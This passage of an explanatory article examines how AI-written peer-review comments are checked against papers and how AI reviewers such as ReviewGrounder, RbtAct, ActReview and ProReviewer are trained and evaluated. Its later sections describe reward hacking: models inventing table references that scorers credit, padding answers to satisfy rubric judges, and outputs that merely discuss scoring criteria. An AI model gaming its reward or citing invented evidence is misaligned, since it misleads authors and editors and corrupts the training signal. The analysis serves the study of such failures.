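A program can list the paper's headings, captions and line numbers, then check whether each one cited in a review comment exists. This catches a comment that cites a nonexistent Table 7, but not one that wrongly cites Table 2 as evidence about speed, because Table 2 exists.

DeepReviewer's criticism of Figure 8 would also pass if the paper has a Figure 8. Catching it requires knowing what the reviewer received. Deng and colleagues could identify these comments only because they knew the models had no images.

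The lookup can wrongly fail an anchor if the program misses a table in a supplementary file or reads a different version of the paper. Authors often add tables between submission and publication, which renumbers later ones, and the published version may have no line numbers. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by checking that each PDF was older than its reviews.

A comment with an invented anchor can still contain a valid request. In the Table 9 comment, the reviewer asks for gradient-boosted trees, which the forecasting paper lacks. Returning the comment to the reviewer for correction would be better than deleting it.

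### Does the passage support the criticism?

Once the checker has found the right passage, it has to test whether the passage supports the reviewer's claim. Existing systems can compare a statement with a source text, but most were built for news, web pages and short documents.

Lin and colleagues tested several of them on peer reviews. They had a language model insert errors, such as a wrong number or a false comparison, into sentences from human reviews. The checkers then had to say whether a review or sentence contained an error. The table gives their accuracy on NeurIPS 2024 papers, with the first row estimated from the published results:

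| Checker | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | About 50% | About 66% |
| Four existing verification systems | 51–52% | 49–64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on altered reviews | 90% | 94% |

The four existing systems were almost useless on whole reviews. GPT-5.2 did much better on single sentences, which is another reason to check each comment separately.

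The fine-tuned model's results are impressive but call for some caution, because it trained on errors made by the same process as the test errors and may partly have learned to recognise that process. The test labels are also imperfect. Lin and colleagues discarded altered sentences that kept the original meaning, but the rest of the paper may not contradict every altered sentence they kept.

The 20 real errors from NeurIPS reviews are a harder test. A version of the model trained only on altered ICLR reviews found all 20, but it also falsely flagged 22.1% of the cases without an error. If each error was in a different review, that is about 250 false alarms, or more than 12 for every real error. An editor could use the model to choose which reviews to reread, but not to reject reviews automatically.

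False alarms are hard to avoid because a good criticism usually goes beyond what the paper says. No passage in the forecasting paper states that two baselines are too few, so a checker that requires support for the whole comment will fail the Table 2 comment. The checker should test only the factual claim that Table 2 contains just linear regression and a seasonal average.

Longer arguments need the same treatment at each step. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer argued that a method for simulating molecules could fail unpredictably when its training examples became too similar. It offered three quotations:

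- The paper says that the method solves a certain matrix equation.
- The authors' code passes the matrix unchanged to a standard routine.
- The routine's documentation warns that some matrices cause errors.

The quotations are good evidence that this piece of code has no safeguard, but they don't show that a harmful matrix came up in any of the paper's simulations. A checker that gives one verdict on the whole comment would hide that difference.

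### Searching for something that is supposedly missing

To confirm an omission, the checker has to search everything the reviewer could have read, which can be a lot. The main texts in the study by Kim and colleagues averaged 8,820 words. Of the 82 papers, 83% had supplementary materials and 74% had code. One paper had 129 supplementary files and one had 8,285 code files. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses, one of which was losing track of material spread across long papers and their supplements.

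A thorough search would catch the false claim that the forecasting paper never gives its years. But a keyword search can miss a method that appears under another name. If gradient-boosted trees appear only under the name of a software package, a search for "gradient-boosted trees" finds nothing and seems to confirm the reviewer's mistake. The same thing happens if a failed extraction loses the table that contains the answer.

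The opposite error is to treat any mention of something as proof that the paper includes it. Suppose a reviewer criticizes a paper for lacking a comparison with gradient-boosted trees, and the paper contains the sentence "We leave a comparison with gradient-boosted trees to future work." A keyword search finds a match, but the sentence confirms the criticism.

Checking a comment against the wrong version of the paper can also make a correct reviewer look careless. If the authors added the trees because the reviewer asked for them, a check against the published version will find them and wrongly reject the comment.

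### Could the fix solve the problem?

The last check is whether the paper has the problem the comment describes, and whether any result of the proposed work could change what readers should believe about the paper. The retraining proposed in the temperature comment fails both parts, because the method doesn't use temperature and the new numbers would match the old ones.

This check can catch a needless fix even when every anchor is real. It is also the hardest check to automate, because the checker has to predict the results of work that nobody has done. It may wrongly reject an exploratory experiment whose value is not yet obvious, or a good suggestion that the reviewer explained badly. It can also approve a relevant fix that would take the authors a year.

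RbtAct gives its top score for actionability only to comments that say what outcome would resolve the issue, which could make the check easier. The reviewer who wrote the temperature comment would have to name a result that could change the conclusion, and might then notice that no result would.

### ReviewGrounder's evidence rules

ReviewGrounder, the system that Li and colleagues built, tries to apply many of these checks while it writes a review. A small model drafts the review. Other models then look for related work and compare the draft's statements about the method and results with the paper. A final model revises the draft under rules that include these:

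- Every major criticism needs an anchor, such as a section, table, equation, dataset or quotation of at most 20 words.
- If the earlier checks found that a statement was false, the final model must correct or remove it.
- If a model can't find support in the text, it records "not_found_in_text". It must not claim that the paper lacks the information, and the final model should ask a question or suggest a clarification instead.
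- The review must not say that the paper cites or compares itself with another work unless the text does so.

The rule about missing information is especially sensible, because authors can answer a question such as "Where do you report the training time?" in one sentence if the answer is in an appendix. But these rules are instructions in a prompt, and a language model can ignore them. In the review that Li and colleagues chose as a showcase, at least four of the seven weaknesses are flat statements that something is missing. One is that the paper omits details of a network's design, with a reference to the section where a reader would expect them. The criticism may be right, but the reference doesn't rule out that the details are in an appendix.

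Some anchors in the same review would also puzzle readers of the paper. "Table baseline.opt" and "Fig. exp.figure.complexity" look like internal labels from the paper's source files. A program with access to those files could find them, but someone with a printed copy would have to guess which table and figure they refer to.

Li and colleagues had a language model score the reviews on eight scales. Two of them bear on invented detail:

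| Reviewer | Evidence-based criticism (0 to 2) | False or contradictory claims (−2 to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| ReviewGrounder | 1.48 | −0.12 |

ReviewGrounder tied its criticisms to the paper far more often than GPT-4o, but the two scored the same on avoiding false claims. GPT-4.1 scored best on avoiding false claims but made almost no criticisms tied to the paper. The penalty for false claims applies to the whole review, and a more detailed review has more chances of a mistake, so these scores don't show that tying criticisms to the paper causes errors.

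The checks do seem to help when the starting point is the same. On about 1,700 papers from other conferences, the draft model alone scored −0.51 for false claims and the full system scored −0.11. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also does the checking and revising in ReviewGrounder, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it makes itself.

ReviewGrounder also treats the paper as the source of truth, which is a problem if the paper is wrong, because a reviewer can quote a false sentence accurately and still mislead readers who trust the quotation. When Li and colleagues inserted invented claims, such as fake record-breaking results, into 100 papers, the system's score for false claims fell from −0.17 to −0.41.

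The scoring rules penalize inventions heavily, but a review's other strengths can make up for them. A clear reference to nonexistent content takes two points off a review's score, and a serious false claim can also reduce its score for evidence from 2 to 0. A review with both penalties and no other faults still gets 10 out of 14, well above GPT-4.1's average of 7.66.

For single comments, it would be safer to give no credit for an anchor until a person or program has found it in the paper. A person should then check any failed lookup, because a problem with the PDF may have caused it.

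## What happens when these scores are used to train AI reviewers?

A scorer that gives full marks to a review comment citing an invented table number distorts one score when an editor uses it once. Training an AI reviewer with the same scorer teaches the reviewer to invent more table numbers. This is reward hacking, in which the training score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

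A common training method called GRPO works like this:

1. The model writes several comments on the same paper, often eight.
2. A scorer gives each comment a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. It makes above-average comments more likely and below-average ones less likely.
4. The slightly changed model moves on to the next paper.

Suppose a model writes the vague comment, the Table 2 comment and the Table 9 comment about the forecasting paper. A scorer that doesn't read the paper gives them 2, 5 and 5. Both 5s are above the average of 4, so training encourages the real criticism and the invented one equally. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but this slows good and bad changes alike.

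Repeated training can turn a small scoring error into a large one. Suppose 5% of a model's comments cite invented tables, and the scorer rates those comments one point too high. A single evaluation would then overstate the model's average score by 0.05 points. If each round of training multiplies the odds of an invented table by 1.5, then after ten rounds 75% of the comments cite one and the average is 0.75 points too high, even though the scorer still overrates each of those comments by one point.

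### Evidence from medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on medical and scientific questions, not on peer review. They trained a small open model with a separate rubric for each question. During training, one LLM judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Three stronger models then checked its decisions.

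The table compares a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The last column covers only the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, and gives the share that all three checkers rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Share of all criteria wrongly credited before training | Share of new credits rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
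| GPT-4o-mini, science | 20% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 5% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 6% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The two columns show that a judge's mistakes make up a much larger share of what the model learns than of the judge's decisions overall. Because the columns have different denominators, the difference between them isn't growth in a single error rate. With the weak judge, the medical model's reward kept rising after its real progress had stopped. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

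The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, that implied the required content but didn't state it, or that were on the right topic but didn't provide what the criterion required. A judge of review comments could easily do the same. If a rubric requires a comment to name a missing baseline and explain why it matters, the judge might give credit to a comment that only names the baseline.

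A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Even then, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so adding more of it raised the score. Scales for review comments have a similar bias because they give credit for an anchor, a reason and a proposed fix.

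When the *PaperCritic* project removed the soundness check from its reward, its AI reviewer still covered about as many reference criticisms, but far fewer of its own points were both sound and important. In early experiments on training SciRM, a scorer, Şahinuç and colleagues saw models try to exploit the reward with responses that only discussed the scoring criteria. They added a penalty for very short and very long outputs, partly to prevent this.

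### RbtAct learns from pairs of human comments

An AI reviewer can be trained without a scorer, which avoids the risk of using a flawed one. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned RbtAct on 13,300 human review comments, then trained it on 21,822 pairs of comments on the same paper and topic. In each pair, the preferred comment was the one that had led the paper's authors further towards a change, according to their rebuttal.

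The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (winner's gain − loser's gain))

A comment's gain is the change in its log probability since the fine-tuning stage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between the winner's and loser's gains. At first both gains are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. With β at 0.5, a gain of 2 for the winner and −1 for the loser reduces the loss to −log σ(1.5) = 0.20.

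The model never receives a score for its own writing, so it can't discover which of its own inventions score well. But it can learn any habit that separates winning comments from losing ones, such as making requests that are easy to satisfy. Length is probably not one of these habits, because winning comments averaged 65 tokens (words or pieces of words) and losing ones averaged 63.

Three experienced reviewers rated comments on 50 papers from 1 to 5:

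| Property | Fine-tuning only | RbtAct | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.28 | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| Specificity | 4.01 | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| Groundedness | 4.16 | 4.30 | 4.35 |
| Helpfulness | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.47 |

Training on pairs was meant to raise actionability, and it did, but it hardly changed helpfulness. GPT-5-chat's comments were slightly less actionable, yet the reviewers found them more helpful. These differences are small and come from only 50 papers, so they are uncertain.

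The human ratings are independent of the training signal, which came from authors' replies. The automatic evaluation is less independent, because GPT-5 sorted those replies into categories and GPT-5-chat was both the judge and one of the competitors. GPT-5-chat ranked the systems on actionability almost as people did (a correlation of 0.94), but agreed with them much less about individual comments (0.52). Wu and colleagues warn that RbtAct can make precise suggestions that authors can't carry out, and that nothing in their setup rigorously checks its comments against the paper.

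### How ActReview learns to propose fixes

Ma and colleagues, whose team largely overlaps with RbtAct's, released ActReview in September 2026. ActReview uses rebuttals to learn what a useful change might look like, rather than which comments led to changes, as RbtAct does. The model's first task is to identify what is wrong. Its second is to propose what to revise, where and how to revise it, and what the revision should achieve.

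The training examples came from about 40,000 criticisms in ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP reviews, each matched with the part of the rebuttal that answered it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each criticism as if the reviewer had thought of the fix. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper didn't explain why its two training techniques should be used together, and the authors replied that each technique had a different role. In the rewritten comment, the reviewer asks for an experiment that tests the first technique alone, the second alone, and both together.

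When people audited 500 rewritten comments, they accepted 84.8%. The most common problem was a fix that the rebuttal didn't clearly support.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 90% of the examples and used the rest for GRPO. For each GRPO example, GPT-5.4 wrote a separate rubric based on several of the model's attempts and two good answers. The rubrics could therefore target the model's own recurring faults, such as vague requests for "more experiments". But they stayed fixed during training, so they couldn't account for faults that appeared later.

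A rubric has two parts. Breaking a hard requirement, such as the ban on inventing content, sets the reward to zero. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 scores each of the other requirements from 1 to 5, and a program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. A rubric for the forecasting paper might look like this:

| Requirement | Weight | Score for the Table 2 comment | Rescaled | Contribution |
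|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for gradient-boosted trees | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Say where to add the results | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Say what the results would show | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Table 2 comment gets 0.8. The Table 9 comment should get 0, but the system has to detect that the table is invented. When Ma and colleagues use this kind of score for testing, a fixed program checks the hard requirements. It can easily find a forbidden word or a missing field, but would struggle to detect an invented experiment.

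### Does a separate rubric for each paper help?

Ma and colleagues compared their reward with two simpler ones. In one, the judge applied the same rubric to every paper. In the other, it scored each output directly on general qualities. GPT-5.4 then rated the trained models:

| Training | Accuracy of claims | Overall quality of claims | Actionability of suggestions | Overall quality of suggestions |
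|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, direct judge score | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, separate rubrics | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric made the model worse on three of the four measures, possibly because it was too general. A generic rubric would give credit for any request for stronger evidence. One paper had tested a method on simple 3D shapes without measuring the results, and the suggestion rubric specific to that paper required an experiment that varied the shapes' curvature or sharp edges, with a named measure of error.

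It is hard to explain why the fixed rubric did so much worse than the direct score, since both applied general criteria to every paper. The confidence intervals cover variation between test cases but not between training runs, so luck in training could account for part of the difference.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics and supplied rewards, so this comparison isn't independent. Human evaluations of the finished model are more informative.

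### Gains in actionability, but not accuracy

Two annotators compared ActReview with other systems on 200 cases. The table shows ActReview's win rate, with ties counting as half a win, so 50 means the systems did equally well. "Grounding" includes specificity.

| Opponent | Grounding of claims | Actionability of suggestions | Accuracy of claims | Accuracy of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
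| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 63.5 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| RbtAct | 58.7 | 54.5 | 64.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 66.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 69.4 |

ActReview beat GPT-5.1 on grounding and actionability. Ma and colleagues describe a "remaining gap in technical accuracy", although the human results against GPT-5.1 look more like a tie. Formatting doesn't explain the lead in actionability, because ActReview's win rate rose to 59.7% when GPT-5.1 used the same output structure.

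Claude judged a sample of the same comparisons as a check on GPT-5.4. The win rates from both models' judgements were, on average, within two points of those from human judgements, so GPT-5.4 didn't seem to favour the model it had helped to train.

The most independent test used 175 cases from 50 new papers. Reviewers identified a weakness in each case and decided what would resolve it, without seeing the original reviews or rebuttals. Annotators then rated the systems' comments from 0 to 2. ActReview and GPT-5.1 scored almost equally on technical correctness (1.66 and 1.64), but ActReview scored much higher on proposing a sufficient fix (1.70 versus 1.23). Both systems were told the type of weakness in advance, so the test measures how well they explain and fix a problem more than how well they find one.

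Reinforcement learning also seems to have improved the substance of the comments. In another human evaluation of 100 cases, the share of outputs with a valid, concrete fix rose from 61% after fine-tuning to 74% after reinforcement learning. The share of actionable outputs with an invalid fix fell from 20% to 10%. The sample is small, but reward hacking would more likely have produced the opposite pattern.

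ActReview still presented one possible fix as the only one in 17% of the 175 cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1. For example, a reviewer might insist on new experiments when the authors could make a narrower claim instead. The rubrics did little to reduce this rate, which was 19% before reinforcement learning, so the problem probably came from the rewritten examples.

Ma and colleagues also report an automatic specificity score, which would be easy to exploit as a reward:

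specificity = anchors + 0.5 × different acronyms + 0.3 × numbers

The Table 2 comment scores 1.3, while the false temperature comment, which mentions Table 7 twice and includes one line number, scores at least 2.9. This formula wasn't part of the reward. ActReview's score for claims fell from 0.96 to 0.57 during reinforcement learning, although the paper's text lists specificity among the improvements.

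### Can ActReview stay silent?

ActReview checks a paper for one type of weakness at a time, from a list of 17. If the paper doesn't have that weakness, the model should answer "None", but its training examples never included such a case.

To test this, Ma and colleagues chose types of weakness that no reviewer had raised. They kept 360 cases in which GPT-5.4 read the paper and judged the weakness to be absent. An author checked 29 of these and agreed with the judgment in 27.

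| Model | Correctly silent when the weakness was absent | Made a claim when a reviewer had raised the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 12.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7% | 96.7% |
| ActReview, fine-tuning only | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| ActReview | 78.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, so the zero-reward rule can't explain all of it. The test may also have been fairly easy, because when Ma and colleagues chose weaknesses that a paper didn't have, they favored categories unrelated to its real weaknesses.

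Even 78.3% would leave many false alarms in a full review. Suppose a paper has three of the 17 types of weakness. If ActReview checks all 17, it will criticise an average of 2.9 types that are present (3 × 0.954) and 3.0 that are absent (14 × 0.217), so about half of the types it criticises would be false alarms. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives 9.6 false alarms.

### ProReviewer investigates the paper

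*ProReviewer* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to gather evidence before it writes a review. The model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. It can mark a claim as supported, then downgrade it to "weak" when it reaches the results. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

The reward has four parts:

- **Valid steps:** a penalty for errors such as citing a nonexistent log entry or stopping before reading all the main sections.
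- **Completeness:** credit for including a summary, a strength, a weakness and an overall score.
- **Score alignment:** credit for an overall score close to the human reviewers' average. This is lenient, since a score two points off on the ten-point scale still earns 0.78 out of 1.
- **Content:** equal credit for grounding and technical depth, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B.

The main evaluation averages five measures, and three of them (grounding, technical depth and score alignment) are also in the reward. None of the three judges in the evaluation supplied the reward, however. Here are their average quality ratings, without score alignment:

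| Judge | ProReviewer, 8 billion parameters | TreeReview, 397 billion parameters | ReviewRL, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4 flash | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| RevUtil's scorer | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

All three judges score ProReviewer above ReviewRL, which was trained with the same reward functions. ProReviewer's lead over the much larger TreeReview depends on the judge. The GPT judge comes from the same company as the reward judge, and RevUtil's scorer comes partly from the same lab as ProReviewer, but these links don't consistently favour ProReviewer.

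The judges' scores differ most on verifiability, where ProReviewer gets 0.42, 0.61 and 0.16 in the order of the table. This may be partly because the evaluation converts RevUtil's "no claim" label to zero, so a simple question gets the lowest possible score instead of being exempted.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching the model to write reviews in a valid format. The share of valid reviews rose from 29.2% after fine-tuning to 98.7% after reinforcement learning. The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.57 across all reviews, but only from 0.43 to 0.58 among the valid ones.

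Two reviewers also checked 120 strengths and weaknesses against the log and the paper. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, and 84.2% of the points passed both checks. In one failure, the model took a number from the wrong row of a table, then cited its mistaken entry as evidence. The reward penalises citations of missing entries but does not directly check whether an entry is true.

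A test with planted errors is more independent of the reward. It used three versions of each of 115 papers, each version with a different logical error. ProReviewer identified 27% of the errors, compared with 17% for ReviewRL and 21% for the best system using the 397-billion-parameter model. When its final review left out a mismatch between a paper's conclusion and results, ProReviewer had noted the problem in its log 44% of the time.
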